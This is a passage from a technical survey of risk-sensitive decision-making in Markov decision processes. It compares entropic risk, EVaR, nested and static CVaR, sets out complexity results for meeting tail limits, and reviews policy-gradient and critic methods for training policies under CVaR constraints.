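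Another option is to relax law invariance. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that the theorem already holds with only two periods, and argue that its version of law invariance is a strong assumption. Suppose two costs are each 1 with probability p, and the agent learns one at time 1 and the other only at time 2. The costs have the same distribution, so law invariance requires them to have equal risk at the start. If risk may also depend on when information arrives, many more rules are time-consistent. Under a mild continuity condition, these are exactly the rules that apply some law-invariant measure to each step in turn. Nested CVaR is one of them.

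### Discounting and runs without a fixed end

A discount factor γ below 1 changes the entropic recursion. At step t the remaining cost counts γ^t as much as it would at the start, and

exp(β · γ^t · Y) = exp((βγ^t) · Y).

The agent therefore acts at step t as though its risk parameter were βγ^t. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, an agent choosing between a certain cost of 4 and a gamble on a cost of 10 accepts the certain cost at steps 0, 1 and 2. From step 3 on, the effective β is below 0.087, the threshold for this choice, and the agent gambles. Late in a long run it is almost risk-neutral. The policy has to depend on the time as well as the state, even if the system never changes and has no deadline.

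Keeping β fixed at every step and restarting the discounting each time does not solve this, because β, measured in the units of the start of the run, then grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that entropic risk is time-consistent if its parameter stays constant, but has only a weaker property if the parameter rises. Under that weaker property, a plan whose risk is certain to be within a limit tomorrow is also within the limit today, but a plan within the limit today may exceed it tomorrow.

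Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, study a version where the agent applies entropic risk to the next state's value at every step and multiplies the result by γ. A single rule, used at every step, is then optimal. However, the value is a nested risk, not the entropic risk of the discounted total. Mortensen and Talebi also prove that, with step rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to learn this value must in the worst case grow at least in proportion to exp(|β|/(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.95, that factor is about 7 for β = 0.1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.5.

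Without discounting, β stays constant, but the entropic risk can be infinite. Planners often justify a discount factor as the probability that the run continues after each step. Discounting and random stopping give the same mean, but *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) shows that they give different entropic risks. Take a system with one state, a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9. The discounted total is always 10, so its entropic risk is 10 for every β. If the run instead continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the total is random with mean 10. Its entropic risk is about 13 at β = 0.05 and about 30 at β = 0.1. It is infinite at β = 0.11, because each extra step multiplies the probability by 0.9 and the exponential of β times the total cost by exp(0.11) ≈ 1.116, and the product of these two factors is above 1.

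A system that stays in a loop with probability p per step, at a cost of c per step, has infinite entropic risk once p·exp(βc) ≥ 1. Su and colleagues prove that if some policy has finite entropic risk, then a policy that depends only on the current state, and not on the time, is optimal among all policies, including those with memory. They assume that runs end with probability 1 under every policy that depends only on the current state, and they allow both positive and negative rewards.

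### From entropic risk to a CVaR limit

Write ρ for the entropic risk of C. Then E[exp(βC)] = exp(βρ), so Chernoff's bound becomes

P(C ≥ M) ≤ exp(−β(M − ρ)).

If the entropic risk ρ is 30 at β = 0.1, the probability that the total cost reaches 100 is at most exp(−7), or about 0.0009, and this bound falls by a factor of ten for every further 23 units. A CVaR limit gives a much looser bound. If costs are never negative and CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 30, then P(C ≥ 100) is at most 0.1 × 30/100 = 0.03.

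The stronger bound comes from a much stricter requirement. A one-in-a-million chance of a total of 1,000 is enough to raise the entropic risk at β = 0.1 to about 862, so a limit of 30 rules out any policy with such a chance. A designer who only wants to limit the average of the worst tenth of outcomes can be less strict and choose β to suit α.

The entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) does this by taking the lowest bound that any β gives. To minimise it, the planner has to minimise over policies and over β:

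min over π of EVaR_α(C) = inf over β > 0 of { min over π of Ent_β(C) + (1/β) log(1/α) }.

The minimisations over policies and over β can be done in either order, unlike the operations in the CVaR recursion over risk levels. The planner can therefore run the entropic recursion once for each β, add (1/β) log(1/α) to the result, and keep the β with the lowest sum. The policy for that β depends only on the state and the time. If the lowest sum is at most d, the policy's CVaR is also at most d.

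The search needs only a finite set of β values. Su and colleagues space them so that the added term falls by a chosen amount δ from each value to the next larger one, which means that 1/β changes in equal steps of δ/log(1/α). Entropic risk rises with β, so skipping the values in between raises the result by at most δ. With α = 0.05, δ = 1 and a smallest β of 0.01, this takes about 300 runs of the recursion. The smallest β has to be low enough that the best entropic risk is within δ of the best mean.

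EVaR stays finite in the one-state example because the search can choose a β below the point where the entropic risk becomes infinite. At α = 0.05, the random total has a CVaR of about 38 and an EVaR of about 55. Su and colleagues also apply the method to a gambler who starts with up to 7 units of capital, wins each bet with probability 0.68 and can quit at any time. At α = 0.2, the best policy is to quit at once. At α = 0.4, the gambler bets one unit at a time and quits when only one unit is left. At α = 0.9, the bets are larger and the gambler is more likely to end with either 7 units or nothing. Each policy lists one bet for each amount of capital, so a person can read and check it.

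A policy whose EVaR exceeds the budget may still have a CVaR within it. In the example with first costs of 0 and 5, always paying gives the lowest EVaR at α = 0.4, which is 9. The policy that pays after 0 and gambles after 5 has an EVaR of about 12.4 but a CVaR of 8.75. With a budget of 8.9, the search over β finds no policy that meets the limit, although this one does.

EVaR and CVaR differ in how far an adversary may change the model's probabilities. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) describes an EVaR adversary who may use any distribution whose relative entropy to the model is at most log(1/α). The CVaR adversary may not multiply any probability by more than 1/α. Every distribution within that limit also meets the entropy bound, so the EVaR adversary can choose any distribution the CVaR adversary can, and others as well.

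*Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* notes that EVaR equals the mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

Marthe and colleagues avoid most of the repeated work in the search over β. They prove that for a fixed deadline, the best entropic policy changes at only a finite number of values of β. In the choice between paying and gambling, there is one such value, 0.087. Their algorithm computes how far each action is from being replaced by the next best one, uses this to find an interval of β in which no action can change, and jumps to the end of that interval. Near a change, it takes small fixed steps. In their tests, it needed up to 15 times fewer evaluations than a regular grid.

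The result is a short list of policies that covers every β. The planner can then compute the CVaR or the probability of a bad outcome for each policy on the list and choose the best one, instead of relying on the EVaR bound. The same list works for every α and every threshold.

Marthe and colleagues tested this on a shop that decides how much stock to order over ten periods, with 20 policies in the list. The table shows each method's probability of making at most a quarter of the best achievable average profit, and its average profit in the worst 5% of runs, where higher is better.

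| Method | Probability of a very low profit, per million runs | Average profit, worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy on the list | 12.6 | 32.54 |
| Policy with the best exponential bound | 23.3 | 32.28 |
| Best policy for the mean | 111 | 31.45 |
| Nested measure | 1,540 | 30.00 |

The list reduces the probability of a very low profit to about a ninth of its value under the best policy for the mean, but it improves the worst 5% by only about 3%. A policy that tracks the profit so far can reduce that probability much further, to 0.63 per million, because profits vary a lot in every period and the best order depends on the profit so far. Marthe and colleagues report that the gap can become insignificant on another test problem with rare rewards.

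### Applying CVaR at every step

Nested CVaR is the other way to plan without a running total. Ruszczyński introduced nested measures of this kind for MDPs in 2010, and Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *An Approximate Solution Method for Large Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, describe the resulting equation. In place of the average over next states, the planner takes their CVaR:

V_t(s) = min over a of CVaR_α[ c(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′) ].

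Each V_{t+1}(s′) is a CVaR, so the value at the start is a CVaR of CVaRs, with as many layers as steps. Under mild technical conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the state and the time. The method also works with a weighted average of the mean and the CVaR at each step, which Petrik and Subramanian use for a portfolio of shares.

Nested CVaR can differ from the CVaR of the total cost. Suppose a run costs 10 if two fair coins both land tails, and 0 otherwise. The total is 10 with probability 0.25, so its static CVaR at α = 0.5 is 5. If both coins are flipped in the same step, the nested CVaR is also 5. If they are flipped in successive steps, the value after a first tails is the CVaR of a half chance of 10, which is 10. The run reaches that state with probability 0.5, so the nested CVaR at the start is also 10, the worst possible cost, even though the total has the same distribution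 in both cases.

With more steps, the difference between nested and static CVaR can become infinite. Suppose each step costs 1 and the run continues after each step with probability 0.1. The mean total is about 1.1 and the static CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 2.2. The nested CVaR is infinite, because at every step the adversary may multiply the probability of continuing by up to 20, and multiplying it by 10 is enough to make continuing certain. Su and colleagues prove that the nested CVaR is infinite whenever the probability of continuing is at least α, and point out that this result contradicts a theorem published in 2021.

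Nested CVaR is sometimes too lax to be a cautious substitute for static CVaR, although examples like these can suggest otherwise. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and a run reaches state B with probability 0.4, where it costs 10 for certain. With probability 0.6 it reaches state A, where it costs 10 with probability 1/6 and 0 otherwise.

The total is 10 with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, so every run in the worst half costs 10 and the static CVaR is 10. To compute the nested CVaR, the planner first finds the CVaR from each state, which is 10 at B and (1/6 × 10)/0.5 ≈ 3.33 at A. At the start, the worst half consists of all the runs through B and a sixth of those through A, so the nested CVaR is (0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 3.33)/0.5 ≈ 8.67. With a budget of 9, the system meets the nested limit but breaks the static one.

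The static adversary doubles the probability of every run that costs 10. This lowers the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.2 but raises the probability of the bad outcome within A from 1/6 to 1, a factor of 6. The nested adversary can raise that probability only to 1/3, because it may not use a factor above 2 at any single step, even if an earlier step has made the state less likely. Nested CVaR is higher than static CVaR when several factors of 1/α multiply along a run, and lower when most of the tail lies in one branch and a few very bad runs lie in another.

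A nested CVaR limit also keeps the mean total cost within the budget. A CVaR is never below the mean, so replacing each nested CVaR with a mean can only lower the result, and the nested means equal the mean total cost.

### Arguments for each choice

| Quantity minimised | What the policy needs to know | What a value of at most d proves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR | State, time, cost so far | The worst fraction α of runs costs at most d on average | Larger problem; the best policy depends on the past |
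| Entropic risk | State, time | P(C ≥ M) ≤ exp(−β(M − d)) for every M | β is hard to choose, and the value can be infinite |
| EVaR | State, time | The same as for static CVaR | Can miss policies that meet the CVaR limit |
| Nested CVaR | State, time | The mean total cost is at most d | Depends on when information arrives; can be above or below static CVaR |

Mortensen and Talebi treat the choice between static and nested risk as a modelling decision. Static risk is often easier to interpret, while nested risk discourages an agent at every step from entering dangerous states, which may be more cautious than an application needs. This restates the dispute about commitment. But in the example with A and B the nested figure is the less cautious one, which weakens the case for nested risk.

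Nested risk is also difficult to audit. An inspector with a list of total costs from past runs can estimate their mean, CVaR or entropic risk, but not their nested CVaR, which also requires the probabilities at every intermediate state. Beiglböck and colleagues defend making risk depend on when uncertainty is resolved, arguing that two costs with the same distribution can have different risks if one stays uncertain for longer. This makes sense for an investor or an operator who can act on early news. But if the limit concerns only the total damage by the end of a run, the timing of the news doesn't affect whether the system has met it.

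Su and colleagues favour EVaR for undiscounted problems because its tail mass is interpretable and its optimal policy depends only on the state. For a limit on static CVaR, it makes sense to compute the lowest EVaR first. If that is within the budget, the planner has a simple policy that provably meets the CVaR limit. Otherwise, the planner can check the CVaR of each policy on Marthe and colleagues' list, and add the running total of cost to the state only if none meets the limit.

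## When can a tail limit be proved in a known model?

A designer who knows the transition probabilities can ask whether a particular policy meets a tail limit, or whether any policy does. Checking one policy is usually manageable because fixing the policy determines the distribution of total cost. Deciding whether any policy meets the limit can be routine or beyond current mathematics, depending mainly on how costs accumulate during a run. Both answers depend on the accuracy of the model's probabilities.

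### Checking one policy

An MDP with a fixed policy is a Markov chain, a system that moves between states at random with known probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot crossing a hospital corridor blocks it until it gets through, at a cost of 1 per minute. The robot gets through in the first minute with probability 0.8. Otherwise it gets stuck and wriggles, which frees it and gets it through with probability 0.5 in each further minute. Multiplying the probabilities for successive minutes gives the distribution of the total cost.

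| Minutes n | Probability that the robot is through | P(C > n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.025 |

At α = 0.05 the VaR is 3, the smallest n with P(C > n) ≤ 0.05. The CVaR also depends on how long the unfinished runs take, but the calculation doesn't have to follow them minute by minute, because a stuck robot always needs 2 more minutes on average. For a system in which every step costs 1, Meggendorfer (2022), in *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, proves that

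CVaR_α(C) = n + (1/α) Σ p_n(s)·e(s),

where n is the VaR, p_n(s) is the probability of being in state s after n steps, and e(s) is the expected cost from s to the end of the run. The sum is the expected excess over n, so this is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula at its minimum. For the robot it gives 3 + (0.05 × 2)/0.05 = 5. At α = 0.08 the VaR is still 3 and the CVaR is 3 + 0.1/0.08 = 4.25, because three-eighths of the worst runs then cost exactly 3.

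Even a small chain can have an enormous VaR. Suppose a machine must pass 20 tests in a row, each with probability 0.5, and starts again after any failure. This chain has only 21 states, but the machine needs about 2.1 million tests on average, and each additional required test roughly doubles that number. Instead of advancing one step at a time, Meggendorfer repeatedly squares the matrix of transition probabilities, which gives the probabilities for 2 steps, then 4, then 8. For this machine, 23 squarings cover more than eight million steps. This keeps the number of arithmetic operations moderate, but an exact calculation still takes exponential time in the worst case because the numbers become extremely long.

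### Deciding whether any policy meets the limit

There are usually far too many policies to check one by one. The next table orders the known results from easy to hard.

| How a run incurs cost | Limit | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| One cost at the end, or a long-run average | CVaR | Polynomial time |
| Several kinds of such costs | A CVaR limit on each | NP-hard |
| Non-negative costs that add up until a goal | Probability of exceeding a budget | Exponential time, PSPACE-hard |
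| Non-negative costs that add up until a goal | CVaR | Exponential time |
| Costs that add up and may be negative | Either | As hard as the Positivity problem |

Polynomial time means that the computing time grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Křetínský and Meggendorfer reach it for a run with a single cost at the end by extending the linear program for average costs. For each final state f, they add the probability x(f) of ending there and the part z(f) of that probability that belongs to the worst fraction α, and they guess the VaR. Final states that cost more than the guess have z(f) = x(f), cheaper ones have z(f) = 0, and those that cost exactly as much can have any value in between. The z(f) must add up to α, and the limit becomes

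Σ z(f)·cost(f) ≤ α·d.

These conditions are all linear. The VaR must equal one of the final costs, so the planner solves one program for each final cost.

The same method works for a long-run average, such as the daily energy use of a pump that runs for years. Every run eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and the policy can then choose the actions that give the lowest average cost in that group. Fluctuations within the group average out, so each group acts like a final state with a known cost. The tail consists of the runs that end up in a group with a high average cost.

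A single CVaR limit of this kind requires neither memory nor randomness, but combining it with a limit on the mean can require randomness. In Křetínský and Meggendorfer's example, converted to costs, a steady action costs 5 and a risky one costs 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1. Suppose the mean may be at most 4 and the CVaR at α = 0.05 at most 8. The steady action has a mean of 5 and the risky one has a CVaR of 10, so each breaks one limit. Choosing the steady action with probability 0.75 and the risky one otherwise meets both limits, with a mean of 4 and a CVaR of 7.5.

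At α = 0.2 the same two actions both have a CVaR of 5, while an even mixture of them has a CVaR of 6.25. A limit of 5 therefore forces the policy to commit to one action. Linear programs handle mixtures well but can't express such either-or choices. When a run incurs several kinds of cost, each with its own CVaR limit, these choices can depend on one another. Křetínský and Meggendorfer prove that finding a policy that meets all the limits is then NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. Checking a fixed policy on a finite chain against any number of these limits still takes only polynomial time.

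### Costs that add up until a goal

*Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) gives the example of a commuter who wants to reach work within 40 minutes on at least 95% of days. Driving has the lowest average time, 33 minutes, but takes 71 minutes in heavy traffic. Taking the train, and waiting if it is late, gets the commuter there within 40 minutes on 99% of days.

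Randour and colleagues find such policies automatically by adding the running total to the state and maximising the probability of reaching the goal within the budget. The time this takes is proportional to the budget, so it grows exponentially with the number of digits needed to write the budget down. A budget of a million has only seven digits, but the enlarged problem has a million copies of every state.

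Haase and Kiefer proved that this question is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A method that is fast for every model and budget is therefore very unlikely. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (Piribauer and Baier, 2024) reports that the question is EXPTIME-complete if the designer combines several conditions on the total cost with "and" and "or". Every method for that version must take exponential time on some inputs.

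For CVaR, Meggendorfer gives two exact algorithms that take exponential time in the worst case. He conjectures that the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Both algorithms apply to runs that end at a goal and have no deadline. They assume that step costs are non-negative whole numbers and that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

The stuck robot illustrates the difficulty if it can also call a porter, who needs exactly three minutes to move it.

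| Policy when stuck | Mean | VaR, α = 0.05 | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep wriggling | 1.4 | 3 | 5 |
| Call the porter | 1.6 | 4 | 4 |

A planner who first minimized VaR, and only then looked for the shortest tail, would choose wriggling and miss the policy with the lower CVaR. Meggendorfer gives a similar example and concludes that an algorithm has to weigh VaR against the length of the tail.

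As with final costs, his linear-programming method guesses the VaR, but the guess can now be any whole number up to the best CVaR found so far, and the program grows with the guess. The alternative takes n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and for each state computes all the pairs (p, E) that some policy can match or improve on, where p is the probability of reaching the goal at a cost of at most n, and E is the expected cost beyond n. These pairs form a region with straight edges. For each action, the algorithm averages the regions of the possible next states, taken at n minus the cost of the step. The state's region is the smallest convex region that contains the results for all the actions.

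For each n, the algorithm finds the smallest E among the pairs with p ≥ 1 − α and records n + E/α. For the robot, no policy gets 95% of runs through within 2 minutes. At n = 3, wriggling has p = 0.95 and E = 0.1, which gives 5. At n = 4, the porter has p = 1 and E = 0, so the result is 4. The algorithm then stops, because a policy's CVaR is never below its VaR, so any larger n would give a CVaR above 4.

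By the minimum formula, n + E/α is at least the policy's CVaR for every n, whatever p is. A planner who cares only about CVaR could therefore drop p and store one number for each state and n, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. The full regions are useful if the designer also wants to limit the quantile.

Meggendorfer tested both algorithms at α = 0.1 on an ordinary desktop computer, giving the program 10 gigabytes of memory. In the grid problem, a robot drives to its charging station and must stand still whenever a wandering janitor comes close. The other two models describe how devices on a FireWire cable choose a leader and how a wireless network avoids collisions between messages.

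| Model | States | Mean cost | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Time, linear programs | Time, regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, width 4 | 1,270 | 6.7 | 11.0 | 2 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Grid, width 16 | 6,396 | 19.3 | 23.6 | 40 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Grid, width 32 | 12,796 | 35.9 | 40.8 | Over an hour | 221 seconds |
| Wireless network | 87,345 | 48.0 | 62.3 | Out of memory | 1 second |
| FireWire | 138,130 | 166.2 | 167.0 | Out of memory | 3 seconds |

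The number of states doesn't predict the running time well. The widest grid has less than a tenth of FireWire's states but takes about 70 times as long, probably because it offers many trade-offs between finishing early and keeping the tail short, so its regions have many corners. In another of Meggendorfer's tests, the steps became much faster once a single strategy was best and most regions had shrunk to one corner.

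The worst case is still much worse than these figures. Meggendorfer constructs an MDP in which batches of runs arrive at the same decision at regular intervals. The choice doesn't matter for the early batches, which finish below the VaR either way, and for the late ones only the mean matters. The agent should take the safer option only for the one batch that lies across the edge of the tail. It may have to count exponentially many steps to recognise that batch.

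A proof also requires a sound method. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), Chow, Tamar and colleagues claimed to compute "globally-optimal policies", but their recursion over risk levels can understate the tail cost.

Model checkers are programs that verify properties of a system from a formal description of it. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) is about Storm, a model checker for MDPs and related models, and cites a method by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues for weighing several cost bounds against each other. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) applies statistical model checking to quantiles and CVaR. This technique simulates runs, so it doesn't need to store every state, but it gives a result with a confidence level instead of a proof.

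### Costs that can be negative

In some problems the total cost can fall as well as rise, as when a battery drains and recharges or a flood basin fills and empties. The planner then has to keep recording the total even above the threshold η, and if the run has no deadline, the total might rise arbitrarily far before it falls back.

Suppose that a state leads back to itself, and that each time the total rises by 1 or falls by 2 with equal probability. The value V(x) of being there with total x then satisfies V(x) = 0.5·V(x + 1) + 0.5·V(x − 2), or

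V(x + 1) = 2·V(x) − V(x − 2).

This is a linear recurrence, a rule that computes each number in a sequence from a fixed number of earlier ones. The Positivity problem is to decide, from the rule and the first few numbers, whether such a sequence ever becomes negative.

For example, let each number be 2.1 times the previous one minus 1.1 times the one before that, starting with 999 and 998.9. The first 73 terms are positive, but the next is about −51. Computing enough terms will reveal a negative one if it exists, but a billion positive terms don't prove that all later terms are positive. Mathematicians can determine whether a negative term ever appears in short recurrences like this one, but nobody has found a method that works for recurrences of every length or proved that none exists. A method for rules that use the previous six terms would require a major breakthrough in the theory of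 how closely fractions can approximate certain irrational numbers.

Piribauer and Baier show how to turn any such sequence into an MDP with whole-number costs of either sign. Small components of the MDP encode the sequence's rule and starting values in the best achievable values at successive totals. Whether some policy beats a given threshold on the CVaR of the total cost, or on the probability of exceeding a budget, then depends on whether the sequence ever becomes negative. They show that a general algorithm for either question, or for quantiles, would solve the Positivity problem, which had been open for decades when they published.

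The difficulty comes from combining negative costs with a choice of actions. For a fixed Markov chain, related quantities, such as the average total cost of the runs that reach a goal, take only polynomial time to compute. Piribauer and Baier's result leaves open whether any algorithm exists, because the Positivity problem may be undecidable.

A designer can often avoid the exact question. A deadline limits the range of the total. Over 1,000 steps with whole-number costs between −10 and 10, only 20,001 totals are possible, so the planner can list them all. Discounting also helps, because the costs after a late enough step add up to less than any chosen error. For a battery without a deadline, there are algorithms that approximate the best achievable probability that the charge ever runs out. An approximation with a known error settles the question unless the best value lies within that error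 of the limit. Few designers would rely on a margin that small, since they rarely know the probabilities so precisely.

Proving that a particular policy is safe is easier still, because a single η with F(η) ≤ d is enough. Failing to find such a policy does not prove that none exists. The Positivity result concerns a general method that always answers correctly, including when no policy meets the limit.

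### Continuous states and the largest cost

Water levels, speeds and temperatures vary continuously, so a planner can't list every state. Control engineers therefore often look for a safe set, the set of starting states from which some policy can meet the limit. In *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021) define safe sets using the CVaR of the largest step cost in a run instead of the total cost. They argue that the highest water level in a storm indicates how much strain the downstream pipes are under at any one moment, which a sum over time would not show.

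Their example has two tanks connected by a valve. Water above 3 feet in one tank or 4 feet in the other spills into a combined sewer, which also carries wastewater and may overflow into a lake or river. The cost at each step can be the larger of the two tanks' excesses over their limits, in feet. A safe set for d = 0.5 and α = 0.05 then contains the starting levels from which an operator can keep the largest excess during a run, averaged over the worst 5% of runs, to at most half a foot.

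To compute the set, the planner records the running maximum z instead of a running total. For a fixed threshold η, let J_t(s, z) be the smallest expected excess of the final maximum over η. At the end, J_T(s, z) = (max{z, c(s)} − η)₊, and before that,

J_t(s, z) = min over a of E[ J_{t+1}(s′, max{z, c(s, a)}) ].

The safe set consists of the states s for which η + J₀(s, z₀)/α is at most d for some η, where z₀ is the lowest possible step cost. As with the total cost, one calculation for each η works for every tail mass and budget. The result is exact if, among other conditions, the costs are bounded and the costs and dynamics are continuous.

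If costs are never negative, the largest single-step cost is at most the total, so a CVaR limit on the total also holds for the largest cost. The same limit on the largest cost does not guarantee the limit on the total, because half a foot of overflow in each of 100 steps gives a largest cost of 0.5 feet and a total of 50 feet.

The running maximum is easier to track over long periods because it never falls and never exceeds the largest possible step cost. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (Wei, Fauß and Chapman, 2021) uses this to extend the method to runs that never end. The best policy depends only on the state and the running maximum, not on the time step. Wei and colleagues compute the values by starting from the excess so far and repeating the recursion until they barely change.

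For the two tanks, Wei and colleagues divided the water levels and the maximum into steps of a tenth of a foot, which gave 65,331 grid points, and used 21 values of η. The calculation took 300 repetitions and 81 hours on 32 processor cores. The code was not optimised and could be made much faster, but a third tank of similar depth would multiply the number of grid points by 50 or more. For city-wide networks, Wei and colleagues hope to use methods that don't need a grid.

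Their numbers are also estimates, even though the theory is exact. The repeated calculation approaches the true risk from below, so stopping early makes a safe set look larger than it is. Wei and colleagues stopped when 20 further repetitions changed the results by less than 0.005 feet, which suggests the remaining error is small but doesn't bound it. The grid also introduces error.

Chapman and colleagues had earlier developed approximations that give a smaller, cautious set, but the set depends on a parameter that needs tuning. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) estimated such sets for a realistic example on a 4-core machine. It also compared CVaR with exponential weighting on a stormwater system and a temperature-control system. Exponential weighting could reduce the mean and variance of the cost, but this did not guarantee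 the lowest average cost over the most harmful outcomes.

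## How well do trained policies keep within a tail limit?

Proving that a policy meets a tail limit requires a list of the system's states, or a grid over them. A robot with dozens of continuous sensor readings has too many states for either, so engineers represent its policy as a neural network and adjust the network's parameters by trial and error, usually in simulation. This training doesn't prove that the finished policy meets the limit, so someone has to run the policy and measure its costs. Tetteh and Fleming tested policies this way on nine simulated tasks. They found policies that kept the tail within the limit for robots that must run without exceeding a speed limit, but none for robots that must steer around hazards, even when the training penalised the tail directly.

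### A gradient from the worst runs

The aim is to maximise the expected reward E[R] while keeping CVaR_α(C) at or below d. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR into a Lagrangian, with a multiplier λ as the price of breaking the limit. In the notation used here, with θ for the policy's parameters, it is

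L(θ, η, λ) = E[R] − λ( η + E[(C − η)₊]/α − d ).

Training changes θ and η to raise L, and λ to lower it.

The gradient in θ comes from a standard argument. Let p_θ(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under the policy, and g(τ) any number computed from the trajectory. Since ∇p = p·∇log p,

∇E[g] = Σ g(τ)·∇p_θ(τ) = E[ g(τ)·∇log p_θ(τ) ].

The probability p_θ(τ) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, which leaves

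S(τ) = Σ over t of ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The learner can compute S(τ) without a model of the system. Applied to L, the argument gives

∇_θ L = E[ S(τ)·( R(τ) − (λ/α)·(C(τ) − η)₊ ) ].

A step along this gradient makes the actions of runs with high reward more likely and the actions of runs that cost more than η less likely. η rises whenever more than a fraction α of runs cost more than η, so it settles near the VaR. λ rises whenever η + E[(C − η)₊]/α is above the budget.

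Only the runs above η contribute to the cost term. With 100 runs per update and α = 0.1, about ten runs contribute, each with its excess multiplied by 1/α = 10. With α = 0.01, only about one contributes, and its excess is multiplied by 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* shows that, under some technical assumptions, the variance of this estimate relative to its squared size scales as 1/(αN) for N runs. A learner that moves from the worst tenth of runs to the worst hundredth therefore needs ten times as many runs for equally reliable updates.

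Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, had already derived the gradient of CVaR itself, for continuous costs:

∇CVaR_α(C) = E[ S(τ)·(C − VaR_α) | C ≥ VaR_α ].

This matches the cost term above when η equals the VaR. Applying the ordinary policy gradient to the worst runs without subtracting the VaR gives the wrong gradient, and Tamar and colleagues prove that the error remains however many runs the learner collects. Suppose a policy takes a risky action with probability 0.5. The risky action's cost is uniformly distributed between 100 and 101, and the alternative costs nothing. At α = 0.1 the VaR is 100.8 and the CVaR is 100.9. For a risky run, the derivative of log p with respect to the probability of the risky action is 1/0.5 = 2, so the correct gradient is 2 × (100.9 − 100.8) = 0.2. Without the subtraction, the result is 2 × 100.9, or about 202. The true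 gradient is small because the worst tenth already consists entirely of risky runs, so making them more common barely changes the average cost of that tenth.

Their own estimator is biased because it estimates the VaR from the same runs, and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. To get more information from each batch when α is small, they use importance sampling, which draws runs from a different distribution and reweights them to correct for the change. This clearly improved a controller they trained to play Tetris. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) also used importance sampling, for a CVaR limit in problems that end at a goal.

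Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, one that no small change of parameters improves. They tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements. For larger problems, the plain gradient has proved hard to use. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, call updating a policy directly with this gradient "fragile". The estimates are noisy, one large step can ruin a policy, and the learner has to wait for each run to end. They trained a four-legged robot under a limit on the worst quarter of its rewards. To steady the training, they capped how much any update could change the policy and used a second network to estimate the unfinished part of each run. In their tests, a version without these two measures was unstable and slower to converge.

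Zeng and Dixit also explain why they limit the tail instead of maximising it. A learner that maximises only the CVaR of reward learns little from its successful runs, whereas the constrained version also uses the average over all runs. On new terrain and under disturbances, their policies achieved nearly twice the mean and tail reward of a standard method. However, at each training update they reset the limit to a mix of its old value and the current quantile. The experiment therefore shows that tail-aware training can make a robot more robust, but the robot had no fixed budget to meet.

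### Critics that predict the tail

Most later methods also train a critic, a network that predicts the remaining cost from the current state and action. The critic learns from every step, not only from whole runs. An ordinary critic predicts only the mean, so to limit a tail, the critic has to predict more of the distribution.

WCSAC, which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and treats the remaining cost as normally distributed. The penalty on an action is then

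μ + σ·φ(z)/α,

where φ is the standard normal density and z the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. At α = 0.1 this is μ + 1.755σ. For the 90/10 policy from the first section, μ is 10 and σ is 30, so the formula gives about 63 instead of the correct 100. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* measured a larger error for probabilities. On a simulated walking robot and a navigation task, a normal distribution with the observed mean and variance predicted that the cost would exceed the budget about once in a billion and once in ten million runs. The observed rates were about two million and 30,000 times higher.

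Newer critics predict a set of quantiles instead. For the quantile at level u, the training loss is u per unit when the prediction is too low and 1 − u per unit when it is too high. The average loss is lowest when a fraction u of outcomes fall below the prediction. Averaging the predicted quantiles at levels above 1 − α estimates CVaR without assuming a shape for the distribution. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) proves that this estimate is off by at most δ/√α, where δ is the root mean square error of the quantiles, so at α = 0.01 the bound is 10δ.

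Even a perfect critic would predict a different tail from the one the budget limits, for two reasons.

Critics usually discount future costs, often by a factor of 0.99 per step, while the budget covers the plain sum over an episode. A robot that enters a hazard on every tenth step, at a cost of 1 each time, has a total cost of 100 after 1,000 steps. That is four times a budget of 25, but the robot's discounted future cost never exceeds about 10.5.

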